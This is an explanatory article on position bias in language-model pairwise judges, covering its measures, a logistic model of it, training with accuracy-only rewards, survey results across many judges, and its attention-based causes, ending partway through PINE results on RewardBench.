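# Position bias in language-model judges and why it is hard to remove after training

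## What a pairwise judge does and how position bias is measured

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. Developers use these judges where human graders would cost too much or take too long, and where there is no answer key for a program to check against. The verdict should depend only on the two answers, but swapping their order, with the wording unchanged, often changes which one the judge picks. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the answer in a particular position, whatever its content.

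*J4R* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2025) describes the usual set-up. A template combines a user's request, two responses labelled A and B, and grading instructions. The judge writes a critique and ends with the letter of the response it prefers. Some templates also permit a tie, while others require a forced choice between A and B.

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, so the answers have no order. Conventional reward models also score each response separately, and *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, contrasts them with pairwise judges on this point. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both formats and identifies drawbacks in each. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. But a judge that grades answers singly may miss a subtle difference between two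 good ones, and its absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise comparisons would if the judge model changed.

### Ranking models and supplying rewards

The first main use of a pairwise judge is to rank other models. Two models answer the same prompts, the judge picks the winners, and the Bradley-Terry statistical model turns the wins into scores. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, list related uses: comparing versions of one model, filtering generated candidates, and sorting documents for human attention.

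Position bias can change which model comes first in such a ranking. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted scores to judges' verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote for testing chatbots. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, ranked first when the fit did not allow for position. When they added a term for position, GPT-4 ranked first and the ranking matched human votes.

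The second use is to supply rewards for training. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Those scores can come from a judge's preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives a well-documented case. To build a reward model for helpfulness, the company had its model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses, four times per pair, with the responses randomly assigned to A or B each time. It averaged the four judgments, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and trained the reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs. The random assignment was meant to reduce position bias, but it doesn't fully balance it, since on average one pair in eight appears in the same order all four times. Any remaining bias passes from the judge to the reward model, and then to the model being trained.

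Some teams use the pairwise judge itself as the reward model, in which case it is called a generative reward model. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes one as a model that writes critiques of the candidate responses and then predicts the preferred one. Much of the research on training judges uses this term.

### The first reports, in 2023

Statisticians have long studied order effects in paired comparisons, work that *DIAL* (2026) traces to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. Research on these effects in language models began in the spring of 2023.

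*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to judge answers to 80 questions from two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT itself. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 as the judge favored the first answer instead, and Vicuna won 51.3% when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. The prompt included an instruction not to let the order affect the judgment.

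A month later Zheng and colleagues ran a test that isolated position bias better. They sampled two answers from the same model, GPT-3.5, to each opening question in MT-Bench and showed them to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. The test was deliberately hard, with answers so similar that even people could not always tell them apart. They also noted that human decisions show position effects. The three newer judges compared in *BayesJudge* (2026) all still favoured the second answer, one of them barely and another strongly.

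### Consistency, flips and direction

All the standard measures come from the same procedure: show each pair in both orders and compare the two verdicts.

Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. A verdict flip occurs when swapping the answers changes which one the judge prefers. The share of pairs with a flip is the flip rate, which Wang and colleagues called the conflict rate. If the judge must always choose one answer, consistency and the flip rate add up to one. Both can be measured without knowing which answer is better, but that knowledge is needed to measure consistent accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the judge is right in both orders.

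A flip also has a direction. A judge that answers "A" to both prompts has picked the first response both times, and one that answers "B" to both has picked the second. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) call these two patterns primacy and recency in *Judging the Judges*.

A hypothetical judge sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders and must choose one answer each time. We know which answer in each pair is better.

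| Outcome over the two orders | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Picks the better answer both times | 38 |
| Picks the worse answer both times | 3 |
| Picks the first place both times | 57 |
| Picks the last place both times | 2 |

Consistency is 41%, the flip rate is 59%, and consistent accuracy is 38%. Ordinary accuracy counts each verdict separately. The 38 pairs judged correctly in both orders contribute 76 right verdicts. Each of the 59 flipped pairs contributes one, because the judge picked each answer once and one of them is better. That makes 135 right verdicts out of 200, an ordinary accuracy of 67.5%.

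The same count works for any judge under forced choice:

accuracy = consistent accuracy + ½ × flip rate

So each flip counts as half a point toward accuracy. A reader who sees only "67.5% accurate" would think the judge mediocre but usable, and would not guess that most of its preferences reverse when the answers are swapped. The flip rate cannot exceed twice the error rate, because each flip contains one wrong verdict. Up to 65% of pairs can therefore flip at 67.5% accuracy, but fewer than half can flip when accuracy is above 75%.

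*Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of accuracy for the same judges. One version required the right answer in both orders, and the other scored one of the two verdicts at random, which on average gives ordinary accuracy. GPT-3.5-turbo trailed GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on both, but by less on the random version. The identity predicts this smaller gap if GPT-3.5-turbo flips more often, because each flipped pair earns half a point on average in the random version and none in the strict one.

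A judge that guesses at random scores 50% on ordinary accuracy and 25% on consistent accuracy. A judge that always answers "A" also scores 50% on ordinary accuracy, but zero on consistent accuracy. A consistent accuracy of 38% is therefore above chance, and comparing it with a 50% baseline would be a mistake.

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, because consistency measures only whether its verdicts stay the same when the order changes. Suppose a second judge is right in both orders on 68 pairs and wrong in both on 32. Its consistency is perfect, but its accuracy is about the same as the first judge's. Running both orders exposes the first judge's 59 doubtful pairs but none of the second judge's 32 errors.

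Published numbers may not be comparable if benchmarks differ in how they order answers or score ties. The identity assumes that both orders count equally. If a benchmark always put the better answer first, the invented judge would score 95% (the 38 pairs plus the 57), and if it always put the better answer second, the judge would score 40%. Ties also break the identity, because swapping the answers can change a verdict from a win to a tie. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues) follows JudgeBench in counting a pair as correct if one verdict is a tie and the other is right, which is more lenient than the strict rule.

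Measuring the direction of the flips takes a separate number. Wei and colleagues define position bias as accuracy with the better answer first minus accuracy with it second. For the invented judge that is 95% minus 40%, or 55 points towards the first place. Shi and colleagues use a "preference fairness" score from −1 (always the first place) to 1 (always the last). For two options without ties, this score is the same measure with the opposite sign. It reduces to last-place flips minus first-place flips, as a share of all pairs, which for this judge is (2 − 57)/100 = −0.55.

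Neither can replace the flip rate. A judge that favors the first answer on half its pairs and the second on the other half has a direction score near zero but may still have a high flip rate.

### Ruling out noise and option names

Some verdict flips are unrelated to order, because language models usually generate text by random sampling and a judge can contradict itself on an identical prompt. Repetition stability measures this as the share of answers that match the most frequent verdict when the same prompt is repeated. Shi and colleagues asked each question three times. With two options and three repeats, a judge choosing at random would average 0.75, so only scores well above that indicate a stable judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B all scored 0.95 or higher on both of the study's benchmarks, so most of their verdict flips were not caused by random sampling.

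Some noise always remains in a judge's verdicts, so a verdict that flips when the answers are swapped doesn't always indicate position bias. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o repeated itself about 97% of the time on identical prompts, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. A judge with no position bias that departs from its usual verdict 2.5% of the time, independently in each order, will flip on up to about 5% of pairs. A flip rate of 6% is therefore weak evidence of bias, while 59% is strong evidence. Wei and colleagues estimate the noise from repeated runs and subtract its effect before they report a bias.

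Xu, Zhou and colleagues interpret low consistency on hard reasoning tasks as a sign that the judge is guessing. A judge that only guessed at random would flip on about half the pairs, with about 25 flips towards each position, whereas the hypothetical judge in the table has 57 flips towards one position and 2 towards the other. Guessing and position bias can still occur together, because a modest bias is enough to decide the verdict when the content gives the judge little to go on.

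Position bias can also be confused with label bias, a tendency to favour a particular option name. In most templates the first answer is also called "A" or "Assistant A", so swapping the answers changes both their positions and their names. Changing the names while keeping the order fixed exposes label bias. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 by renaming the assistants. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75.0% of pairs under the default names. Under the new names, it favoured the first on 11.2% and the second on 28.7%, and its consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2%. Much of its apparent preference for the first position was therefore a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's consistency hardly changed, going from 65.0% to 66.2%. Many later experiments swap only the answers, so the position bias they report may include some label bias.

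### A model of a judge with two numbers

Counting flips describes what a judge does. To reason about what training or correction will do to it, a small model is useful. Let

s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

be the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability: s(0) is 0.5, s(2) is about 0.88 and s(−2) about 0.12. Give the judge a content preference q, its pull towards the better answer, and a position term b, its pull towards the first place. Then

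- with the better answer first, the judge is right with probability s(q + b);
- with the better answer second, it is right with probability s(q − b).

The two pulls add together when they favor the same answer and counteract each other when they favor different answers. A negative b means that the judge tends to favor the answer shown last.

Liu and colleagues use a version of this model, as do Xu, Zeng and colleagues. In Liu and colleagues' version, q is the quality difference between the answers multiplied by the judge's sensitivity to quality, and b is the judge's position effect.

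The invented judge was right 95% of the time with the better answer first and 40% with it second. Converting both figures to log-odds (the inverse of s) gives q + b = 2.94 and q − b = −0.41, so q is about 1.27 and b about 1.67. If every pair had these values and the two verdicts were independent draws, the model would reproduce the table: 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 for being right both times, 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 for choosing the first answer both times, and so on. If b were zero, accuracy would be s(1.27), about 78%. The lean lowers this judge's ordinary accuracy by some ten points and makes it wrong more often than right when the better answer comes second.

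Unlike most biases, position bias can be measured from the judge's verdicts alone, without an answer key. For either answer in a pair, b is half the difference between the log-odds that the judge chooses it when it is first and when it is last. The answer is the same in both positions, so its quality cancels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues show that this does not work for other preferences, such as one for longer answers. An answer's length does not change with its position, and a model in which the judge prefers length fits the verdicts exactly as well as one in which the longer answers are better. An estimate of q from verdicts alone can therefore include a preference for length or formatting as well as the effect of real quality.

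The model explains why close pairs flip most. If the judge always gives its more probable verdict, with no sampling, it flips exactly when b is larger than q in absolute size. A big quality gap means a large q, which a moderate b cannot overturn. With GPT-4 as judge, Wang and colleagues found that 46.3% of verdicts conflicted when Vicuna was compared with ChatGPT, a close rival, and 5.0% when Vicuna was compared with the weaker Alpaca-13B. Shi and colleagues found the same relation between quality gap and consistency across 15 judges. A flip rate therefore depends on the set of pairs as well as the judge, and the same judge will flip more often on hard pairs than on easy ones with no change in b.

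Averaging the two orders gives ½[s(q + b) + s(q − b)], which is ordinary accuracy again. For two equally good answers the average is exactly one half, so the position bias cancels, but the averaged verdict is still less responsive to quality than the judge's underlying content preference. Liu and colleagues calculate that, near equal quality, the log-odds of the averaged verdict rise with quality only 1 − D² times as fast as those of the underlying preference, where D = 2s(b) − 1 is the judge's net preference for the first place when the answers are equal. If the judge picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the averaged verdict responds to quality only 36% as strongly.

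Describing a judge with one q and one b is a simplification, because both can differ from pair to pair. The lean that b measures can even change direction. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 leaned slightly toward the last position on one benchmark and toward the first on the other. A single b fitted to a whole dataset is an average, possibly over leans in opposite directions.

### Learning from checkable rewards

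Most of the recent training experiments on judges use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a simple program can compute by comparing the output with a known answer. Judging suits this method well because the verdict is one letter, though the critique may run to hundreds of words. If the dataset records which answer is better, the program only has to check the letter.

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, often about as large as the model in training, to estimate how good an output one should expect. GRPO does without it and compares outputs with one another:

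1. Sample a group of G outputs for the same prompt.
2. Give each output i a reward r_i.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation.
5. Update the model so that outputs with positive results become more likely and those with negative results less likely.

Steps 3 and 4 produce the advantage, which measures how much better than its group's average an output scored:

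A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Every token (word or word fragment) of an output gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces or discourages the critique and the verdict together. Training limits each update by capping how much a change in an output's probability can count and by penalizing the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. The group size was 64 outputs per question in DeepSeekMath and 16 in DeepSeek-R1.

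When the better answer comes second, the invented judge gives four right verdicts, on average, in ten sampled outputs. If right verdicts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, a group with four right verdicts has a mean reward of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Each right output then has an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49, about 1.22, and each wrong one about −0.82. If all ten were right, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group.

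The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also produces larger advantages for prompts on which nearly all outputs are right or nearly all are wrong. If nine outputs are right and one is wrong, each right output gets an advantage of 0.33 and the wrong one gets −3.

The reward for judges is typically as simple as in this example. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard form, which is 1 if the predicted label matches the recorded preference and 0 otherwise. Xu, Zhou and colleagues add half a point for correct formatting and subtract half a point for incorrect formatting. Both are accuracy-only rewards, which are calculated from the correctness of a single verdict, and sometimes its format, without comparing the two orders of a pair. A consistency reward depends on the judge's verdicts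 in both orders.

An accuracy-only reward depends on the judge's verdict, not on how the judge reached it. *EnGRICH* notes that a judge may reach the correct preference even when its critique is unreliable. Similarly, when the better answer comes first, a judge earns the same reward for choosing "A" whether it compared the answers or favoured the first position. In standard GRPO, all the outputs in a group respond to the same prompt, with the two answers in the same order. The swapped prompt, where the same bias would produce a wrong verdict, belongs to another group, if it is in the training data at all.

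## How strongly current judges favour one position

Shi and colleagues ran one of the largest surveys of position bias, collecting over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The judges compared pairs of answers from two benchmarks. For MT-Bench, 30 chatbots had each answered 80 questions across eight tasks, such as coding, maths and writing, and the study paired each answer with Vicuna-13B's. For DevBench, a set of software-design problems, ten models had answered eight questions in each of 14 tasks, and each answer was paired with a human's solution. Each judge read every pair in both orders, so it received 4,800 prompts from MT-Bench and 2,240 from DevBench.

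Consistency on MT-Bench ranged from 57% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 82% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The range on DevBench was much wider, from 23% for Claude 3 Haiku to 89% for Llama-3.3-70B. That range excludes Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave no usable verdict on 96% of DevBench prompts. An appendix adds seven open models, two of which appear in the last rows of the table below. "Lean" is the study's preference fairness score, so a positive number means the judge favoured the last answer.

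| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench lean | DevBench consistency | DevBench lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 0.01 | 76% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −0.12 | 80% | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | −0.05 | 89% | −0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 0.18 | 23% | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | 0.05 | 12% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | −0.21 | 54% | −0.45 |

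Eleven of the 15 original judges leaned towards the last answer on MT-Bench, though several did so only very slightly. Llama 4 Scout looked like one of the better judges on MT-Bench, but on DevBench it nearly always picked the last answer. Its repetition stability there was 0.98, so it wasn't guessing. Checking it only on chatbot answers would not have revealed this bias on software designs.

Comparisons between the two benchmarks need care because the judges could call a tie on only one of them. A tie option could raise or lower how often a judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Shi and colleagues contradict themselves about which benchmark allowed ties, naming DevBench in the main text and MT-Bench in the appendix.

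### Close answers flip most

To show that close pairs flip most, Shi and colleagues needed a measure of quality. They had no outside one, so they estimated it from each model's win rate against its fixed opponent:

win rate = (consistent wins + ½ × consistent ties + ½ × inconsistent pairs) / all pairs

The quality gap between two models is how far one model's win rate against the other is from one half. On MT-Bench, every judge in the study is least consistent when the win rate is near one half and becomes more consistent towards either extreme, where one model nearly always wins.

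Part of the valley follows from how the win rate is calculated. An inconsistent pair counts as half a win whatever caused the inconsistency, so frequent flips pull the win rate towards one half. If a judge is consistent on a share c of the pairs, the win rate must lie between (1 − c)/2 and (1 + c)/2, so the gap between it and one half can't exceed c/2. A gap of 0.4 therefore requires a consistency of at least 80%.

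The relation doesn't depend on this measure alone, since Wang and colleagues found it without such a formula, by sorting the pairs by opponent. But the effect is probably weaker than it appears in the survey.

The same caution applies to the regressions Shi and colleagues used to compare possible causes. They removed one factor at a time and measured how much the unexplained variation rose. For consistency on MT-Bench, removing either the quality gap or the judge's identity raised it by about 25%. On DevBench, removing the judge's identity raised it by 153%, and removing the gap raised it by 24%. For the lean, meaning which position the judge favours, removing the gap on MT-Bench raised it by only 1.5%, while removing the judge's identity raised it by 46%. So a small gap makes a flip more likely, and the direction of the flip depends mostly on the judge. Answer length had very little effect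 on consistency or lean.

Most pairs on these benchmarks are easy to judge. On more than half of the MT-Bench pairs, at least 12 of the 15 judges agreed. An average flip rate therefore combines many pairs on which order rarely changes the verdict with a smaller number on which it often does.

### Newer judges

*BayesJudge*, from October 2026, gives counts for three lightweight models on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. Each judge compared two summaries of the same article in both orders, at temperature zero and with the option of a tie. These are the pairs on which the verdict depended on the order:

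| Judge | Order-biased pairs | First place both times | Last place both times | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The "other" pairs are presumably those on which a judge called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. The table doesn't give the total number of pairs, but the study drew 1,000 from SummEval. If the counts cover all of them, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 91% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's for 14%.

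*BayesJudge* also estimates a position coefficient of −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The coefficient counts twice in the log-odds between the two answers, so the position term b of the two-number model is about −4.7, −1.1 and −0.2. If two answers were equally good and ties were not allowed, judges with these values would pick the second answer 99%, 76% and 55% of the time. The uncertainty band for DeepSeek-V4-Flash includes zero, but its raw counts still suggest a small lean, because a judge with no position bias would rarely produce a split as uneven as 68 to 38.

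Soumik (2026), in a different paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Soumik compared nine debiasing strategies on five judges between April and June 2025 and found position bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Style bias, here a preference for markdown formatting over the same content in plain prose, ran from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it on 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Soumik calls position bias negligible in these models and suggests that better instruction tuning has reduced it.

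The style result is convincing for four of the judges. The position result rests on a very easy test of 50 pairs, in which the two answers were identical and "tie" was a permitted verdict. A judge that detects the duplication can return a tie, which hides any preference it has for one position. On 50 pairs, a score of 0.04 is a net difference of two verdicts.

Soumik's own MT-Bench results contain many more order effects. One of the nine strategies judges each of 400 pairs in both orders and records a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree. If this produces more ties than judging in a single order, the extra ties must come from disagreements, so the order changed the verdict for at least that many pairs.

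| Judge | Ties, one order | Ties, both orders | Order changed the verdict on at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 83 | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14 | 67 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 54 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 51 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 131 | 8% |

Soumik distinguishes "position bias" from "position sensitivity", the tendency to reverse a verdict when the order changes. The headline figure of 0.04 measures only position bias.

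A second benchmark in the same study, LLMBar, complicates the link between quality and flips. In each of its pairs one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial attractions. Recording a tie on every disagreement lowered GPT-4o's accuracy there from 73% to 62%, which means that on roughly one pair in nine GPT-4o had been right in the first order and gave a different verdict in the second. A large real difference in quality doesn't protect a verdict if the judge detects only a small one. (On MT-Bench the same rule raised agreement with human labels slightly for all five judges. The human labels there include 24% ties, so a recorded tie is often correct.)

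The most recent figures for a frontier model come from Lech Mazur's position bias benchmark, launched in April (Mazur, 2026). Judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, once in each order. The median judge flipped on 45% of the pairs with decisive verdicts, and on average the judges picked the first version 63% of the time. GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning effort, was the worst at 66%, which is more than guessing would produce, so the extra reasoning evidently didn't remove the bias.

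Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may well be better judges than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4's score is a good reason not to assume that more capable models have less position bias.

### Why the figures disagree

Much of the conflict between results comes from measuring different things. On MT-Bench, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a net lean of only 0.01 towards one position, but its verdicts were inconsistent on 18% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Setting ties aside, that means it picked whichever answer came last in both orders on about 9% of pairs, and whichever came first on about another 9%.

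Random sampling explains some of those flips. With two options and three repeats, the share of pairs that flip by chance is twice the difference between the stability score and one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stability was 0.96, so chance accounts for about 8 of the 18 percentage points. The remaining 10 suggest that order does affect this judge, favouring the first position on some pairs and the last on others, which a single measure of its overall lean would not show.

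Bias rates are also hard to compare when their denominators differ. In *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the last position in 87% of its order-biased pairs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 83%. These percentages are similar, but one judge had nearly three times as many order-biased pairs as the other. Mazur's flip rates cover only decisive verdicts, so they are hard to compare with rates over all pairs.

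The pairs also differ in how hard they are to judge. Mazur's stories differ by only a few edits, so one would expect a high flip rate. Shi and colleagues' MT-Bench pairs include answers from many weak 2023 chatbots, which makes most verdicts easy. Soumik's pairs are identical answers, but a judge can recognise them as identical, and the right verdict is then obvious.

Even the direction of the bias can vary for the same model. GPT-4o-mini clearly favoured the last summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) it significantly favoured the first position on a set of 29 tasks. Yagubyan also put each question to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times without changing anything, and their preferences flipped 13.6% of the time on average. A flip rate of 14% after swapping the order of the answers would therefore not be evidence of position bias in these judges.

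The prompt can also affect the measured bias. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, describes a prompt that was meant to reduce bias but lowered the share of "A" choices to 26.6% in a set-up that had been more balanced. When Soumik asked Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step, the share of ties in its MT-Bench verdicts fell from 24% to 4%, enough to shift any measure that treats ties specially.

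Developers can't be very confident that any of these figures will hold for a new task. To find out how biased a judge is, they need to test it on the pairs and with the prompt they will use in practice.

### What the bias does to rankings and best-of-N selection

A ranking of models averages over many prompts. If the order of the answers is random, position bias favours each model about equally often, and its main effect is to make the ranking less sensitive to real differences. The bias is a bigger problem in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N answers to one prompt and a judge picks one to give to a user or use as training data. The judge keeps only one answer per prompt, so the bias can't average out. The candidates also come from the same model and tend to be close in quality, which is when swapping their order most often changes the judge's choice.

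In a knockout between four equally good answers, where the winner of the first match appears first in the final, an unbiased judge would choose each answer a quarter of the time. With the position bias that *BayesJudge* estimates for GPT-4o-mini (b = −1.14), the fourth answer wins 57% of the time and the first answer 6%. This does no harm when the answers are equally good, but a better answer that an unbiased judge would choose 73% of the time (q = 1) wins only 46% of the time when it comes first.

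Position still affects judges' choices when they see all the candidates at once. Shi and colleagues gave four judges lists of three answers and rotated them so that each answer appeared in each position once. GPT-4o chose the same winner in every rotation for 68% of the lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 67%, Gemini 1.5 Pro for 55% and GPT-3.5-Turbo for 34%. All four were more consistent on pairs, but the comparison isn't exact because the pairs involved a fixed opponent and the lists did not.

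A pointwise judge, which scores each answer alone, can still have position bias, because its prompt often contains a rubric that lists the possible scores and their descriptions in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight judges by rotating this list. For a five-point scale they used ten orders, five running forwards and five backwards, so that every score appeared twice in every place. A judge that attended only to the descriptions would then choose the score in each place 20% of the time.

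On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. Scales with two or nine points generally produced more bias than scales with three or five.

To test how position bias affects which answer is selected, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues ranked four candidate answers per prompt in two ways. One ranking averaged ten scores from the usual order, 1 to 5, and the other averaged one score from each of the ten rotated orders. The top-ranked answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. GPT-OSS-20B produced both extremes, one on MT-Bench and the other on SummEval. The average rank correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.65 to 0.85. For comparison, reversing one of the six pairs in a ranking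 of four answers without ties gives a correlation of 0.67.

GPT-OSS-120B had almost no average lean, but its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. As with pairwise judges, a small average can coexist with large effects on individual items. Some of these changes are probably broken ties. At temperature zero, ten runs of the same prompt give nearly the same whole-number score each time, so several candidates may share the top score. Averaging over different orders produces fractional scores that separate them. The 15% to 41% is therefore better read as the share of selections that the choice of procedure can alter than as the share that are wrong because of position bias.

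The order of criteria also affects scores. When one prompt asked for several scores, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. Randomising the score options while keeping the criteria in a fixed order does not address this effect.

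Changing the sampling temperature made no visible difference to the score-option bias, and more reasoning effort had no consistent effect on the GPT-OSS models. An instruction to ignore the order of the options left the estimated bias at 99% of its original size, while worked examples at both ends of the scale reduced it to 66%. Averaging over different orders improved agreement with human raters mainly for the strongly biased judges. Among the judges that benefited, using three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from using ten.

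## Where the preference for a position arises inside the network

Almost every current language model is a transformer, which passes text through a stack of layers. The text enters as tokens, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called its representation. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace position bias to causal attention and position encoding, the two parts of this design that depend on token order. Every other operation in a layer processes each token separately and gives the same result wherever the token appears.

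Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. Each token produces a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network compares that token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. Each layer runs this step in many parallel heads, each with its own learned parameters.

### How order enters

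Language models learn by predicting the next token, so each prediction must not use later text. Causal attention enforces this by letting each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

Suppose a prompt contains a question, answer X, answer Y and a request to pick the better one, in that order. The network's representation of X can depend on the question but not on Y. Its representation of Y can depend on both the question and X, so it can already reflect that Y's final number differs from X's. If Y comes first, the roles reverse. The representations of the closing request and the judge's critique can depend on both answers, but only the second answer's representation was computed with access to the other answer.

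Position encoding gives the network each token's position. The most common kind, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on their distance as well as their content, and it tends to fall as the distance grows. Since the verdict comes after the answers, this tends to favor the last one.

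*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why causal attention tends to favour early tokens. If three tokens each spread their attention evenly over themselves and any earlier tokens, then after one layer the third token draws a third of its content from each of the three. After two layers, it draws 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself, because the first token's content also reaches it through the second. In a network made only of attention, with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added.

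Real models don't behave like that. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to residual connections, which carry each token's representation around the attention step and add it back afterwards. If half of every update in the three-token example comes from this bypass, two layers give shares of 32%, 24% and 44%, so the first and last tokens each outweigh the middle one. In ten pretrained models, the average distance between predicted and actual token influence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 when predictions included the measured strength of the bypass and 0.62 when they used attention alone.

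However, greater influence on the next token can make an answer lose if the influential part is a mistake. The earliest tokens in a judge's prompt also usually belong to the instructions rather than to the first answer.

### PINE

Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a method called PINE (position-invariant inference) on their diagnosis. It changes how a trained model computes attention and leaves the weights alone. For a pair of answers it works like this:

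1. Mark each answer as a separate block.
2. Let the tokens of each answer attend to the whole of the other answer. Within an answer, attention stays causal, so word order still counts.
3. When an answer's tokens act as queries, give that answer the last positions and put the other one before it. The model learned from text in which queries never precede their keys.
4. For each token after the answers, measure its similarity to each answer: compute its attention weights with position encoding switched off, add them up over the answer and divide by the answer's length.
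5. Give the more similar answer the positions nearer to that token.
6. Do this in every layer and every head.

Suppose the question has 10 tokens and answers X and Y have 100 each. When X's tokens attend to Y, X's queries take positions 111 to 210 and Y's keys take positions 11 to 110. The positions are reversed when Y's tokens attend to X. For a later token that is more similar to X, X takes positions 111 to 210. These positions don't depend on which answer came first in the prompt.

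The method requires no training, and a layer-by-layer proof shows that swapping the order of the answers cannot change the output. A token's initial representation depends only on the token. If the representations entering a layer are the same in both orders, then so are the similarities, the assigned positions and the results of attention. The layer's remaining operations process each token separately, so the next layer also receives the same input in both orders, and so on up to the verdict.

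PINE's guarantee covers the order of fixed blocks of text, so each answer must keep its label, such as "Response A", when it moves. Swapping the answers under fixed labels changes the text itself, so PINE does not address label bias.

A method can also make a judge consistent while giving it a new bias. In pilot experiments, Wang, Zhang and colleagues summed the similarity scores without dividing by length, and this replaced the position bias with a length bias.

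### Results on RewardBench

The main test used RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of answer pairs covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, the last made up of maths and code. The judges were nine open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2.5 families, all dating from 2024. Each judged the pairs with the better answer first, with it second, in random order, and with PINE. These are the accuracies on the reasoning pairs, in per cent, with the average of the two fixed orders added:

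| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Random order | PINE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen-1.5-1.8B | 43.3 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen-1.5-4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
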